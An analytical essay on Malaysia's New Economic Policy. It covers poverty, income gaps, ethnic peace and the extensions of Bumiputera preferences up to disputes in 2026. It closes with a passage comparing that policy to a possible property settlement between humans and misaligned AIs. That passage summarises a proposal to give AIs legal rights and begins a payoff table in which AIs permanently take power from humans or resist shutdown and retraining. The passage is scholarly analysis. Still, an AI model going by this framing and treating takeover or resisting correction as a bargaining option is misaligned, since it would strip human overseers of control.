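Malaysia has not had another ethnic riot on the scale of May 1969. The NEP's planners had hoped to prevent one by reducing Malay poverty and the income gap between ethnic groups, which they saw as obstacles to national unity. Both shrank, but it is harder to tell whether this prevented another such riot, because the economy was also growing, the government was jailing opponents, and people remembered the riots.

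### Poverty

The government planned to cut the peninsula's poverty rate from 49.3 per cent in 1970 to 16.7 per cent in 1990. By its own count, the 1990 rate was about 17 per cent. The table shows official poverty rates and the income gap, using figures that Jomo reproduces. The last column gives average Chinese household income for every ringgit of average Bumiputera household income.

| Year | Poverty rate (%) | Chinese household income per RM1 of Bumiputera income |
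|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 49.3 | 2.29 |
| 1976 | 39.6 | 2.28 |
| 1984 | 18.4 | 1.76 |
| 1987 | 17.3 | 1.65 |
| 1990 | 17 | 1.74 |
| 1999 | 7.5 | 1.74 |
| 2002 | 5.1 | 1.80 |

The figures are for Peninsular Malaysia, except the 1999 and 2002 poverty rates, which cover the whole country. Lee puts the 1970 poverty rate at 64.8 per cent for Malays, 39.2 per cent for Indians and 26 per cent for Chinese, so even a programme that treated all poor families alike would have helped Malays most.

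Jomo accepts that poverty fell a great deal but does not trust the exact figures. Part of the recorded fall may have come from a lower poverty line, which dropped from RM33 per person a month in 1970 to RM30.30 in 1987, measured in 1970 prices. The government may also have broadened its definition of income. In its plan for 1986 to 1990, it favoured counting the food that families grew for themselves, the rental value of their homes and the full value of public services such as schools and clinics. On that definition, a farming family could rise above the poverty line without earning any more money.

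Some of the official numbers also look inconsistent. The number of poor households among rubber smallholders supposedly rose from 68,500 in 1984 to 83,100 in 1987, while their poverty rate fell from 42.7 to 40 per cent. Both can be true only if the total number of these households grew by almost 30 per cent in three years, when people were leaving farming. Jomo reports the change in the number of poor households as a fall of 23 per cent, but his figures imply a rise. Other choices made poverty look worse than it was. If officials had measured income per person instead of per household, the 1987 rate would have been 12.4 per cent.

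Most of the fall in poverty came from economic growth. Farmers who owned land became more productive, and many young people left the villages for other work. The NEP's poverty programmes concentrated on rice farmers, rubber and coconut smallholders, and fishermen, and largely ignored labourers on estates, in mines and on public works. Jomo thinks full employment, which pushed up wages, helped landless Malay farm workers more than any government scheme did.

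Thailand and Indonesia also cut poverty sharply as they grew, and neither had a comparable programme. Martin Ravallion, an economist who specialised in measuring poverty, compares countries' long-term records in *Ethnic Inequality and Poverty in Malaysia Since 1969*, a post on his website. Thailand is the only country he knows of that reduced its poverty rate faster than Malaysia, measured by Malaysia's poverty line.

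Ravallion also thought the poverty line was far too low for a country as rich as Malaysia had become. The government more than doubled it in 2020. By the new line, 5.1 per cent of households were poor in 2024, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Household Income Malaysia, 2024* (2025). The rate was 6.6 per cent for Bumiputera, 3.2 per cent for Indians and 1.5 per cent for Chinese. In Sabah it was 17.7 per cent.

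### The income gap

The income gap hardly changed between 1970 and 1976, narrowed quickly until the late 1980s and then stopped narrowing, so it did not shrink in step with poverty. EHM's *Interethnic income inequality in Malaysia* finds a similar pattern in a series that runs to 2024. Bumiputera were catching up from the 1970s to the mid-1980s, and again for some years after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, but made little progress in between or since about 2010. The article warns that the data from before 1984 are inconsistent. In 2024 the average Chinese household received RM11,494 a month and the average Bumiputera household RM8,220, a ratio of 1.40.

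Between 1987 and 1999 the poverty rate more than halved, while the income gap between Malays and Chinese Malaysians widened slightly. Brown notes that the economy was growing very fast for much of this time. Growth alone was therefore enough to lift Malays out of poverty, but apparently not to help them catch up with Chinese Malaysians. The gap narrowed most while the government was pushing hardest for Malays to get better jobs, and stopped narrowing after it relaxed the rules for manufacturers. The second period in which the gap narrowed is harder to credit to the NEP, which had ended years earlier, although many of its preferences continued.

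Between 1970 and 1984, the income gap between Bumiputera and Chinese households grew in ringgit even though it shrank as a ratio. In 1978 prices, the average Bumiputera household's monthly income rose from RM276 to RM616, and the average Chinese household's rose from RM632 to RM1,086. The ratio of Chinese to Bumiputera income fell from 2.29 to 1.76, but the difference rose from RM356 to RM470. Because these figures are adjusted for inflation, the gap in what the average households could afford to buy also grew.

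Part of the income gap between Chinese Malaysians and Bumiputera arises because more Chinese Malaysians live in urban areas, where incomes are higher. About 94 per cent of working-age Chinese Malaysians live in urban areas, compared with 70 per cent of Bumiputera. EHM calculates that the median urban Bumiputera household receives more than 80 sen for every ringgit that the median urban Chinese household receives. Among the poorest 40 per cent of urban households, the figure is above 90 sen.

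The NEP set no target for household income. The government set one only decades later, in its Twelfth Malaysia Plan, which aimed to raise the median Bumiputera income from 73 per cent of the Chinese median in 2019 to 88 per cent in 2025. By 2024 the figure had reached 74 per cent, and the next plan dropped the target.

### Ravallion's study of growth and redistribution

Most of the rise in Bumiputera household incomes came from growth shared by all groups. After inflation, the average income of all households on the peninsula rose by 87 per cent between 1970 and 1984. The average Bumiputera household's income rose by RM340 a month, to RM616. If it had grown at the overall rate, it would have reached RM517, so shared growth accounts for RM241 of the gain and faster-than-average growth for the other RM99. The average Chinese household received 8 per cent less than it would have if all groups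 had gained at the same rate, but still 72 per cent more than in 1970.

Ravallion made a more thorough comparison in *Ethnic inequality and poverty in Malaysia since May 1969. Part 1* (2020) and a second part on poverty, using 18 national household surveys spanning fifty years. He had to rely on summary tables because researchers cannot freely use the original survey answers.

He measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income. An index of inequality between ethnic groups is calculated as if everyone received the average income of their own group, so it leaves out differences within each group.

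With two groups, this between-group index equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of total income. Suppose Bumiputera are 60 per cent of a population and Chinese are the other 40 per cent. If the average Chinese income is 2.29 times the Bumiputera average, as in 1970, Bumiputera receive 39.6 per cent of all income, and the index is 0.60 − 0.396 = 0.204. At the 2024 ratio of 1.40, they receive 51.7 per cent, and the index falls to 0.083.

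Malaysia's overall Gini index fell from 0.51 in 1970 to 0.40 in 2016. Ravallion finds that the fall in inequality between ethnic groups can account for all of this decline. He also finds that the extra growth in Bumiputera incomes benefited rich and poor Bumiputera by about the same percentage, though that percentage was worth far more ringgit to a rich family. This weakens the common criticism that the policy enriched only a few well-connected Malays.

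Redistribution between ethnic groups did much less to reduce poverty. The official rate fell from about 50 per cent to almost zero over the period, and redistribution accounts for about 10 per cent of that fall, or roughly 5 percentage points. General economic growth accounts for most of the rest. Jesudason's view is that the government sacrificed growth to help Malays. Ravallion found no sign that reducing ethnic inequality had slowed the economy, but he thinks this needs more research.

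His method measures how far the groups' average incomes converged, whatever the reason, so his results do not show how much of the change the NEP caused. Some Malays would have moved to the towns and found better jobs without quotas, as villagers did in Thailand.

### Incomes at the top

Household surveys understate the incomes of the very rich, some of whom do not take part or do not report everything they earn. In *Income Inequality and Ethnic Cleavages in Malaysia*, Khalid and Yang (2019) tried to correct for this by using tax records to adjust the number of people with high incomes in the government's surveys from 1984 to 2014. For the years from 2002, they also added the profits that companies had kept instead of paying out to shareholders. In 2014 the richest 1 per cent of adults received 8 per cent of all income according to the survey, 13 per cent after the tax correction and 15 per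 cent after adding retained profits as well.

The surveys available to them recorded ethnic group only from 2002, so they can compare the groups only after the NEP had ended. The table gives their main results for 2002 to 2014. The growth rates are annual averages per adult, adjusted for inflation.

| | Bumiputera | Chinese | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth, whole group | 4.9% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
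| Income growth, members of the richest 1% | 8.3% | −0.6% | 3.4% |
| Share of the richest 1% of adults, 2002 | 24% | 72% | 3% |
| Share of the richest 1% of adults, 2014 | 33% | 60% | 6% |

Chinese Malaysians were still heavily over-represented among the rich in 2014, when they made up about 24 per cent of the population. Bumiputera made up nearly three-quarters of the poorer half of adults throughout the period. Bumiputera in this half also gained, and about two-thirds of the increase in their share of national income came from wages, so better-paid jobs evidently mattered more to poorer Malays than company shares did.

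The fall in incomes among the richest Chinese is less certain than it appears in the table. Khalid and Yang divided company profits between ethnic groups according to the official ownership figures, which put the Chinese share at 47 per cent in 2006 and 32 per cent in 2011. Malaysians have long disputed these figures. Khalid and Yang also could not count profits that Malaysian-owned companies kept abroad. Malaysians' direct investments overseas grew from 18 to 67 per cent of national income between 2002 and 2016, and Khalid and Yang acknowledge that if Chinese owners held a large part of these investments, their estimates understate Chinese incomes at the top.

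### Ethnic violence after 1969

Ethnic clashes since the 1969 riots have been local and much smaller. The deadliest was probably in March 2001 around Kampung Medan, a poor area on the edge of Kuala Lumpur, where fighting between Malays and Indians killed six people and injured dozens. In January 2010 arsonists attacked several churches after a court allowed a Catholic newspaper to use the word "Allah" for God, but nobody died. In July 2015 an accusation of theft at Low Yat Plaza, a shopping centre in the capital, led to a brawl between Malays and Chinese that injured several people. In November 2018 rioters at a Hindu temple in Selangor injured a firefighter, who later died.

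Poor Malays and poor Indians fought each other at Kampung Medan, so ethnic violence does not require a wide income gap. Maznah Mohamad sees tension between Malays and Indians as one of several newer dangers to ethnic peace. The NEP focused on Malays and Chinese, with little attention to Indian estate workers, who were often as poor as Malay villagers but could not claim the preferences.

Luck may also partly explain why there was no large riot during the NEP. Malaya had two large outbreaks of ethnic violence between 1945 and 1969, one after the Japanese surrender and the other in May 1969. If such outbreaks happened at random at that rate, about one in five 20-year periods would pass without any, compared with about one in eighty 55-year periods. Two outbreaks are too few to give a reliable rate, but the 55 years without one since 1969 suggest that something in Malaysia changed.

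### Rival explanations for the peace

The income gap between Malays and Chinese Malaysians was as wide in 1976 as it had been in 1970, and state agencies held most of the shares that Malays had supposedly gained. Redistribution therefore cannot have kept the peace at first by making Malays relatively richer. Malays may have been willing to wait because the government had promised to act. Maznah describes a group of scholars who believe the NEP calmed mass discontent whether or not it narrowed the gaps.

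Other scholars credit economic growth with preventing violence, because it let the government help Malays while other people's incomes also rose. The recessions are the best test of this explanation. Average household income on the peninsula, adjusted for inflation, fell by 4 per cent between 1984 and 1987, and the economy shrank again in 1998. Neither recession led to a large riot. But ethnic tension rose in 1987, and the Operasi Lalang arrests may have prevented violence when growth no longer could. In 1998 many Malays directed their anger at UMNO's leaders and the businessmen close to them rather than at Chinese shopkeepers.

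Indonesia offers some evidence that growth and repression are not enough to prevent ethnic violence. Under Suharto it had three decades of fast growth, falling poverty and harsh government, but no large programme to bring indigenous Indonesians into business and the professions. When the Asian financial crisis brought down his government in 1998, mobs in Jakarta attacked Chinese homes and shops. However, the crisis was much deeper in Indonesia than in Malaysia, and the Indonesian state lost control of the streets, while UMNO stayed in power. Thailand also had a prosperous Chinese minority and no programme like the NEP, and it got through the crisis without anti-Chinese riots. But its Chinese minority had mixed with the majority far more than Malaysia's had.

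Repression probably mattered most in the first years, when soldiers had only recently left the streets and the government had just banned debate on Malay privileges. It seems to have mattered less later. Opposition gains in the 1969 election set off the riots, but in 2018, after the Internal Security Act had been repealed, the opposition won a national election and took office peacefully.

Fear of a repeat of the 1969 riots may have restrained both sides. Maznah cites Heng's view that Chinese Malaysians learned from the riots that political bargaining was no match for a Malay-controlled army and police. Malays also had reason to be careful, because they were only a slight majority and the Chinese minority was large enough to defend itself. By 2018, most voters were too young to remember the riots, but parents and politicians could have passed the fear on to them.

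Maznah thinks scholars give the NEP too much credit. She points instead to the successful campaign for the Malay language, the Islamic revival of the 1970s and 1980s, the spread of political patronage and Mahathir's populism. The status of Malay had been one of the disputes before the riots, and the government could satisfy many Malays on it without transferring shares or jobs. A study of the NEP's economic results alone might therefore credit them with peace that the language policy helped bring about.

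The planners wanted national unity, which requires more than peace. Jomo concludes that the government largely met the NEP's economic targets, though later than planned, but that relations between ethnic groups did not clearly improve. He believes the policy probably reduced Malay resentment of non-Malay dominance in business and the professions. It also created new resentment, especially in the middle classes, where Malays and non-Malays competed for the same university places, jobs and contracts. This rivalry affected people who had no part in it, because politicians treated the interests of Malay and Chinese elites as those of whole communities. Lee finds that ethnic groups live together peacefully but that progress towards unity has fallen short and, in some areas, reversed.

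The NEP made Malays less resentful and Chinese Malaysians more so, which could still have made a riot less likely without improving relations between them. A Malay crowd had started the violence in 1969, and the police and army were largely Malay. Chinese Malaysians who resented the NEP were more likely to emigrate or move their money abroad than to fight.

### How to tell the causes apart

Large riots are too rare to show which explanation is right, but district records of smaller clashes could help. If redistribution prevented violence, clashes should have become rarer where Malays gained the most jobs relative to their neighbours, even among districts whose economies grew equally fast. If growth was the main reason for the peace, clashes should have risen and fallen with unemployment, regardless of quotas. If repression prevented violence, clashes should have increased after the government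 released detainees or relaxed its laws. If fear of another 1969 prevented violence, its effect should have been strongest in the neighbourhoods where people had died.

Researchers could also follow up people who applied to university under the quotas. Malay students who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one would have been similar before they applied. If the successful applicants trusted Chinese Malaysians more twenty years later, this would suggest that getting a place increased their trust. The same comparison among Chinese applicants would show how much resentment rejection caused. Neither comparison would measure the NEP's effect on people who never applied to university, who were most of the population in the 1970s.

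The main obstacle to studying the NEP years is limited data. The government does not make the original household survey records freely available. Khalid and Yang obtained some of them with official help, but their files from before 2002 did not identify anyone's ethnic group.

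## Whether the preferences end: the 1990 deadline and its extensions

The NEP officially ended in 1990, but every Malaysian government since then has kept preferences for Bumiputera in public universities, government jobs and public contracts. In the 1970s Chinese Malaysians could tolerate the policy more easily if they believed the government would one day end it. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others have good reason to believe it, either because breaking it would badly hurt the promiser or because the promiser cannot break it. A promise to end the NEP in 1990 would have met neither condition well, because no court could enforce a five-year plan, Malays were a growing majority of voters, and UMNO had already rejected a time limit on Malay preferences in 1957.

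### What the plans said about 1990

The government never clearly promised to end the preferences. Lee found that the plans gave 1971 to 1990 as the policy's period and set its targets for 1990, but left open what would happen afterwards. In the 1971 plan, the government hoped to reach its goal of full economic partnership "within one generation", but added in passing that a Bumiputera business class might take longer to create. In the far more detailed 1976 plan, it did not consider whether twenty years would be enough.

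The planners also set a single date for programmes that had little in common. University quotas, share purchases and business loans had started in different years, and each could have had its own timetable. Because they shared one date, Malaysians came to argue as if either every preference had to end in 1990 or none did. The planners also did not say how they would judge whether Bumiputera were ready to compete without help. Reaching 30 per cent ownership would not show this, since state funds could buy the shares for Bumiputera who still had little experience of running companies.

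The ownership target was also a poor stopping point because it measured how much Bumiputera owned, not how much they had received. Suppose the government allots them 1.5 per cent of all share capital every year, and they sell 8 per cent of their holdings each year to other groups. Their share would level off at 18.75 per cent (1.5 ÷ 0.08), where sales equal new allotments, and never reach the 30 per cent target. After fifty years, the government would have allotted them a total of 75 percentage points, but their share would still be 11 points short.

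These rates are invented, but the official Bumiputera share has stayed near 20 per cent since the mid-1980s, and Bumiputera have sold most of the shares they received. Other groups do not lose everything the government allots to Bumiputera, since they can buy the shares back, but they pay the market price for shares that companies often had to issue at a discount.

### The consultative council and the plan of 1991

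Chinese parties in the coalition began to press for an end to the preferences well before the deadline. At a seminar in 1984, Gerakan presented its own estimates, which put Bumiputera ownership above 30 per cent already. Its president, Lim Keng Yaik, said the quotas had helped many Bumiputera to rise but had deprived "many young and qualified non-Bumiputeras", and he wanted the quotas to end as soon as possible. Gerakan still supported the fight against poverty, but proposed helping people according to economic need rather than ethnic group.

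The MCA called for a national forum on what should follow the NEP, and in January 1989 the government set up the National Economic Consultative Council. Its 150 members, half Bumiputera and half not, came from many parties and organisations. Mahathir had reason to look for wider support after the leadership fight in UMNO and the mass arrests of 1987.

Most of the council's discussions were friendly, but arguments in the working group on restructuring became so bitter that some members walked out. Much of the dispute was about how to measure share ownership. Members widely assumed that the policy would end once Bumiputera owned 30 per cent of shares, so winning the dispute over measurement could help a side win the argument over quotas.

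In 1989 the MCA also proposed selecting people by merit and need, but it eventually conceded. One reason, according to Lee, was that non-Malay students were more certain of university places under an ethnic quota than under one based on income. By the 2000s Bumiputera made up nearly three-quarters of the poorer half of Malaysian adults. If universities had filled all their places from that half in proportion to numbers, non-Bumiputera would have received about a quarter of them, compared with the 40 per cent the government had offered them in the early 1980s.

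The council's report, delivered in February 1991, recorded complaints from both sides, including non-Bumiputera anger about university admissions and Bumiputera disappointment with business opportunities. It also warned against privatisation and the pursuit of political favours. The government ignored the council's proposal for a National Unity Commission to oversee the policy, but agreed with its main point, that the NEP's framework should stay. UMNO's general assembly had already demanded an extension in 1989, and Mahathir had said publicly that ethnic quotas would stay. Lee doubts that the council would have dismantled the preferences even without this pressure.

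The new policy, the National Development Policy, ran from 1991 to 2000 under the slogan "growth with equity". It lacked the NEP's firm targets and deadlines, and many people disputed this vagueness at the time. The government expanded redistribution after 1990, although many Malaysians came to believe that it had shrunk. The government started another unit trust for Bumiputera savers and two agencies that financed small Bumiputera businesses, and it sped up the sale of state enterprises to Bumiputera businesspeople.

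Even so, Chinese Malaysians received the new policy warmly. Heng's study attributes this to the policy's emphasis on growth and deregulation, and to concessions on culture and education. The economy had grown by 9.3 per cent a year between 1987 and 1990, about twice as fast as earlier in the decade, and new private colleges soon gave Chinese students an alternative to the public universities. The government could let the deadline pass without a crisis because it had found other opportunities for many of the people whom the quotas excluded. It also avoided setting a new deadline that those people could hold it to.

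In the same year Mahathir published Vision 2020, a thirty-year programme in which he hoped for "fully competitive Bumiputeras, on par with non-Bumiputeras". Competitiveness would have been a better test of when to end the preferences than a share of company ownership. But Lee finds that the government did little to pursue that goal, and a national convention on the programme that December avoided the subject of Bumiputera preferences altogether.

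### The New Economic Model of 2010

The next serious proposal for change came after the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in Parliament in 2008. Najib Razak, who became prime minister the following year, tried to win back non-Malay voters. In 2009 his government relaxed the share rules in several service industries. It also set up Ekuinas, a state investment company that would buy stakes in businesses to promote Bumiputera ownership by other means.

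The New Economic Model, published by the government's advisers in 2010, proposed helping the poorest 40 per cent of households regardless of ethnicity and setting up an Equal Opportunities Commission. A new Malay organisation, Perkasa, led a fierce campaign against the plan, and Najib in effect withdrew it. From 2012 he promoted new programmes for Bumiputera businesses instead.

Lee argues that both sides had misread the document. It stated that affirmative action "will continue" and proposed favouring more capable Bumiputera businesses over less capable ones. It did not mention most existing programmes, such as pre-university colleges or state unit trusts. Perkasa therefore defeated a much smaller reform than the one it feared. Any later government considering ending the preferences had to expect at least as much opposition.

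Lee also disagrees with writers who blame the preferences' survival mainly on well-connected businessmen. Opinion polls show solid support for special access among Malays, many of whom have benefited from it. In his view, the programmes gave people access without teaching enough of them how to manage once they had it, so many Malays still feel unready for open competition.

The opposition parties also kept the preferences when they gained power. They had campaigned for help based on need, but did not replace the existing system after winning several states in 2008 or the federal government in 2018. Their federal government's long-term plan in 2019 praised the NEP and repeated that Bumiputera had not reached 30 per cent ownership. Every party needed Malay votes to govern, so none could credibly promise minorities that it would end the preferences.

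The current plan, PuTERA35, runs to 2035. According to Abdul Malik (2026), in *Ekuiti Bumiputera IPS*, the economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Nasir, told reporters that the plan would strengthen Bumiputera without undesirable effects on the wider economy. This limits how the government will pursue the policy but does not commit it to ending the preferences. Because preferences continued past the 1990 deadline, Malaysians have little reason to assume that they will stop when PuTERA35 ends.

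### The ownership disputes of 2026

One recent dispute was about who may own tuition centres and other private schools. Bumiputera had to own at least 30 per cent of any private limited company that ran one. Kamaruzaman (2026), in *Sole proprietor or Sdn Bhd?*, traces this condition to a 2006 policy statement and earlier guidelines. Stefan Soh, who had run a tuition centre in his own name for 18 years, first heard of it about five years ago, when he wanted to turn the business into a company. To avoid sharing ownership, owners like Soh had to remain sole proprietors, who are personally liable for their business's debts.

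In September 2026 some owners feared the education ministry would enforce the rule from 2027 and refuse to renew their registration. On 20 September the ministry replied that the rule was not new but that it would ask the Cabinet to review it, according to Malaysiakini's *Edu Ministry to propose cabinet review of 2006 tuition centre bumiputera equity* (2026). The next day the ministry announced it would no longer apply the rule. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia removes bumiputera equity requirement for some private education institutions* (2026), it said the decision followed discussions with the trade ministry.

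Other ministers quickly cast doubt on the Education Ministry's removal of the bumiputera equity rule for private education. Malaysiakini's *Miti denies role in Edu Ministry's scrapping of bumi equity rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry denied any role and said the policy belonged to the economy ministry. On 24 September, Akmal said the Cabinet had to approve any removal of the rule because it involved a collective government decision from 2009, according to The Star's *Bumiputera equity requirement for private education should be referred to Cabinet* (2026).

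Perkasa demanded that the 30% Bumiputera equity requirement stay, according to Samsu Hadi (2026), in *Perkasa desak syarat ekuiti Bumiputera 30% dikekalkan*. Another objection, in Samsu Hadi's *IPS* (2026), was that the government had not explained what would replace it. Ahmad (2026), in *Industri pendidikan swasta dan ekuiti Bumiputera*, calls private education a big industry and asks how much of it Bumiputera own, not how many work in it. In MalaysiaGazette's *Mansuh ekuiti bumiputera* (2026), a critic of the Democratic Action Party asked whether the Cabinet had formally approved the change for which the party was getting credit.

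People who welcomed the change also wanted a firmer commitment. In Borneo Post's *Provide long-term clarity on 30 pct Bumiputera equity rule* (2026), a Sabah state assemblyman asks the ministry for long-term certainty. In The Star's *Conflicting statements over bumiputra equity rule causing anxiety among private education players* (2026), an MCA official complains that the conflicting statements have made school owners anxious. The Cabinet had apparently announced no decision by early December 2026. The education ministry had told owners they no longer needed Bumiputera shareholders, but the economy minister's objection still stood.

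The other dispute was about property that government-linked companies and state investment funds wanted to sell. To buy non-residential property worth at least RM20 million from them, a company needed 30 per cent Bumiputera ownership. In November 2025 the economy ministry raised this to 50 per cent. The law firm Zul Rafique & Partners reports that the ministry used the higher figure for applications it received from 17 December, even if the parties had signed their contract earlier. The ministry's published guidelines still gave 30 per cent.

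Lim Guan Eng, the former finance minister, criticised the increase in May 2026, pointing out that no Chinese Malaysian had objected when the richest Bumiputera businessman, Syed Mokhtar Albukhary, paid RM2 billion for a large stake in the property developer Eco World and its sister company. According to the law firm, the ministry went back to 30 per cent in early August, and companies it had turned away could apply again. Malaysiakini's *Govt reverses 50pct bumi equity rule for companies that want to buy* (2026) reports that Akmal confirmed the reversal to Parliament on 20 October. The announced requirement was still 30 per cent in early December.

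The 50 per cent rule lasted less than nine months. It limited who could buy property without taking any from its owners, and by excluding some bidders it may even have lowered the prices state-owned companies received. Still, a ministry had gone beyond the usual 30 per cent without publishing a new rule. Both disputes ended, at least for the time being, with looser requirements, but neither outcome gave businesses much protection against another policy change.

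### Whether the extension broke a promise

Critics nickname the NEP the "Never Ending Policy". They argue that minorities tolerated it as a twenty-year sacrifice, and that the government then made it permanent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of RM1,000 a year is worth about RM12,500 today if it lasts twenty years and RM20,000, or 60 per cent more, if it never ends.

Lee rejects the charge in Fulcrum's *The NEP at 50*, where he writes of "promises it never made". He is right about the wording of the plans, but he accepts that they encouraged some expectation of an end. The government benefited from leaving the matter vague, because Chinese politicians could tell their supporters that the policy was temporary, while UMNO could tell Malays that it would last until they had caught up. Minorities who relied on the date had some reason to feel misled, even though the government had broken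 no written promise.

Defenders of the extension reply that Bumiputera ownership was still well short of the 30 per cent target in 1990. If the target mattered more than the date, the government was entitled to continue.

This argument works for the share-ownership rules but not for the rest of the policy. By 1990 Bumiputera were already overrepresented in public jobs, and the government had met or exceeded its targets for public university enrolment. If preferences were supposed to end once their targets were met, officials should have begun to reduce them in these areas, but Lee finds that they hardly discussed it. Politicians used the missed ownership target to justify the whole system of preferences, including the parts that had already met their targets.

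It is also unclear whether the share rules help to meet their own target. Ibrahim Sani, a former head of the government agency Yayasan Peneraju, complained at a forum in October 2026 that nobody had published a comprehensive study of whether the 30 per cent requirement had improved the economic standing of Bumiputera. He warned that it encourages owners to name Bumiputera shareholders who take no real part in the business (Kamaruzaman, 2026, *No study shows 30pct equity rule helps bumiputera, says ex-govt agency chief*). If he is right, preferences kept until the target is met could last indefinitely.

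Lee would give each programme its own timetable and reduce preferences as Bumiputera become able to compete without them. This addresses the main fault of the 1990 deadline, which set the same end date for very different programmes. But readiness is harder to measure than ownership, and a government that wanted to delay could always say that its supporters were not ready yet. Minorities would need an independent body to judge progress before they could rely on a promise to reduce preferences.

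### Persistence without general seizure

The preferences continued for decades after their 1990 deadline, but they did not become a general seizure of Chinese property. The table lists some of the main changes since then.

| Date | Change | Effect on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | New unit trust, new business lenders and more privatisation | Wider |
| 2001–02 | Some Bumiputera-only programmes admit 10 per cent from other groups | Narrower |
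| 2009 | Looser share rules in several service industries | Narrower |
| 2010–12 | Retreat from the New Economic Model; new Bumiputera business programmes | Wider |
| November 2025 | Required Bumiputera stake for buyers of large state-linked properties rises to 50 per cent | Wider |
| August 2026 | The same requirement returns to 30 per cent | Narrower |
| September 2026 | Education ministry drops the 30 per cent rule for private schools | Narrower, if the Cabinet agrees |

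These changes have widened some preferences and narrowed others. If taking a little always led a government to take more, most of the changes would have gone in the same direction. The government kept the preferences past the date when many people expected them to end, but it has mostly kept to the amount that planners chose in the 1970s, and its general ownership target is still 30 per cent.

Chinese business owners and students have therefore had very different experiences. Manufacturers cared most about how much of their companies the state could demand, and the limit on that largely held, but school-leavers cared more about when the quotas would end. Someone who missed a university place in 1975 could now have a grandchild applying to universities that still favour Bumiputera.

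Making Malays into owners may also have limited the transfer. Millions of Bumiputera hold units in state-run trusts, and government-linked companies make up a large part of the stock market. Confiscation that frightened investors would now reduce the value of Malay savings as well as Chinese savings. Bumiputera had much less to lose in 1970, when they owned hardly any shares. But Malay ownership could eventually work against Chinese owners, because a majority with its own managers and capital depends less on Chinese managers and capital.

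More than half a century without general seizure is strong evidence that the NEP did not make seizure inevitable, but weaker evidence that it will never happen. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, Malaysia would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding seizure over the 55 years from 1971 to 2026, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 58 per cent, so the record gives little reason to rule out that level of risk. A 1 per cent annual risk would still add up to about 39 per cent over the next fifty years, enough to matter to a family deciding whether to keep all its savings in the country.

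## The argument that humans and AIs could agree on property and gradual transfer

Chinese Malaysians kept most of their property, though the government could have taken far more of it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think humans and advanced AIs could reach a comparable arrangement, in which the stronger side leaves the other's property largely alone because it expects to do better that way. They have in mind AIs that can pursue their own goals over long periods without supervision. They argue from cases such as Alaska and the Cherokee lands, and do not draw the parallels with Malaysia themselves.

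### Which side humans would be on

Humans could be in the position of the Malays, making the laws and commanding the police and the army while AIs do more and more of the productive work. A human government could then treat AIs somewhat as Malaysia treated Chinese business, claiming a share of their earnings for the public but leaving them enough to keep working.

Alternatively, AIs could be in the position of the Malays, as the larger and stronger group, while humans owned most of the land and companies. Humans would then face the same question as Chinese Malaysians after 1969: how much would the other side take? But most Chinese Malaysians did work that the country needed, while humans might become rentiers, living on income from property and doing no productive work. That would make them more like the British shareholders of Malaya's rubber companies.

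Humans might start in one position and end up in the other, because AIs can copy themselves and save what they earn. Guive Assadi, who wants AIs to have property rights, expects them to control most property eventually, almost regardless of what humans do. He said in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety, that AIs will work better than humans, earn higher wages and invest the money.

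An invented example shows how a human stake in AI earnings would affect this. Suppose AIs own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. AIs will own more than half of all wealth after about 42 years, and the human share will then approach zero. If humans instead take 30 per cent of the AIs' gains each year and save the money, AIs will need about 78 years to own more than half, and the human share will never fall below 37.5 per cent.

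The stake would protect humans only as long as they could collect it. For the first few decades they could enforce it through their own courts and police. Later they would need the consent of the AIs, who would be richer than humans and possibly stronger. If humans had used their earlier power to take everything the AIs earned, they would be badly placed to ask for moderation.

### The present law and the proposals of 2026

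AIs cannot own anything under current law. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI has no legal rights or duties and belongs to the company that made it. If an AI earned $1,000 by writing software, the money would belong to its owner. The owner could promise the AI a share, break the promise without penalty, and delete the AI if it objected.

Some politicians want to make sure this does not change. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic member of Kentucky's legislature, was introducing a bill to confirm that an AI cannot be a person. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

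Other politicians want the public to own part of the companies that make AIs. In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" under one plan, while Anthropic was staying out. Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for the new plan.

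Proposals for government stakes in AI companies vary widely in size. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated 5 per cent for all the leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50 per cent, which would give the government a portfolio of $7 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, calls such a fund bad policy and argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance funds like Norway's.

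Malaysia's target of 30 per cent lies between Altman's figure of 5 per cent and Sanders's of 50 per cent. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives for OpenAI, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Donating new shares is in effect a discounted share issue at a price of zero, so each old share would lose 5 per cent of its value under Altman's figure and half under Sanders's.

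The existing shareholders would bear that loss, and they are humans or institutions that humans own. These proposals would therefore redistribute wealth among humans, as the NEP redistributed it among Malaysians. The AIs would own nothing before or after, so they would need to be given something to offer before humans could bargain with them.

### Why trade could be worth more than conflict

In a 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to hold property and to sue people who harm them. They focus on AIs that are at least partly "misaligned", meaning that the AIs pursue goals their makers did not want, and that are strong enough to have a chance of defeating humans but not strong enough to be sure of it.

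The argument begins with a simple game that describes the present legal position. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or otherwise stopping them from pursuing their goals. For AIs, it means permanently taking power away from humans. The numbers in the table are invented measures of how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
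|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
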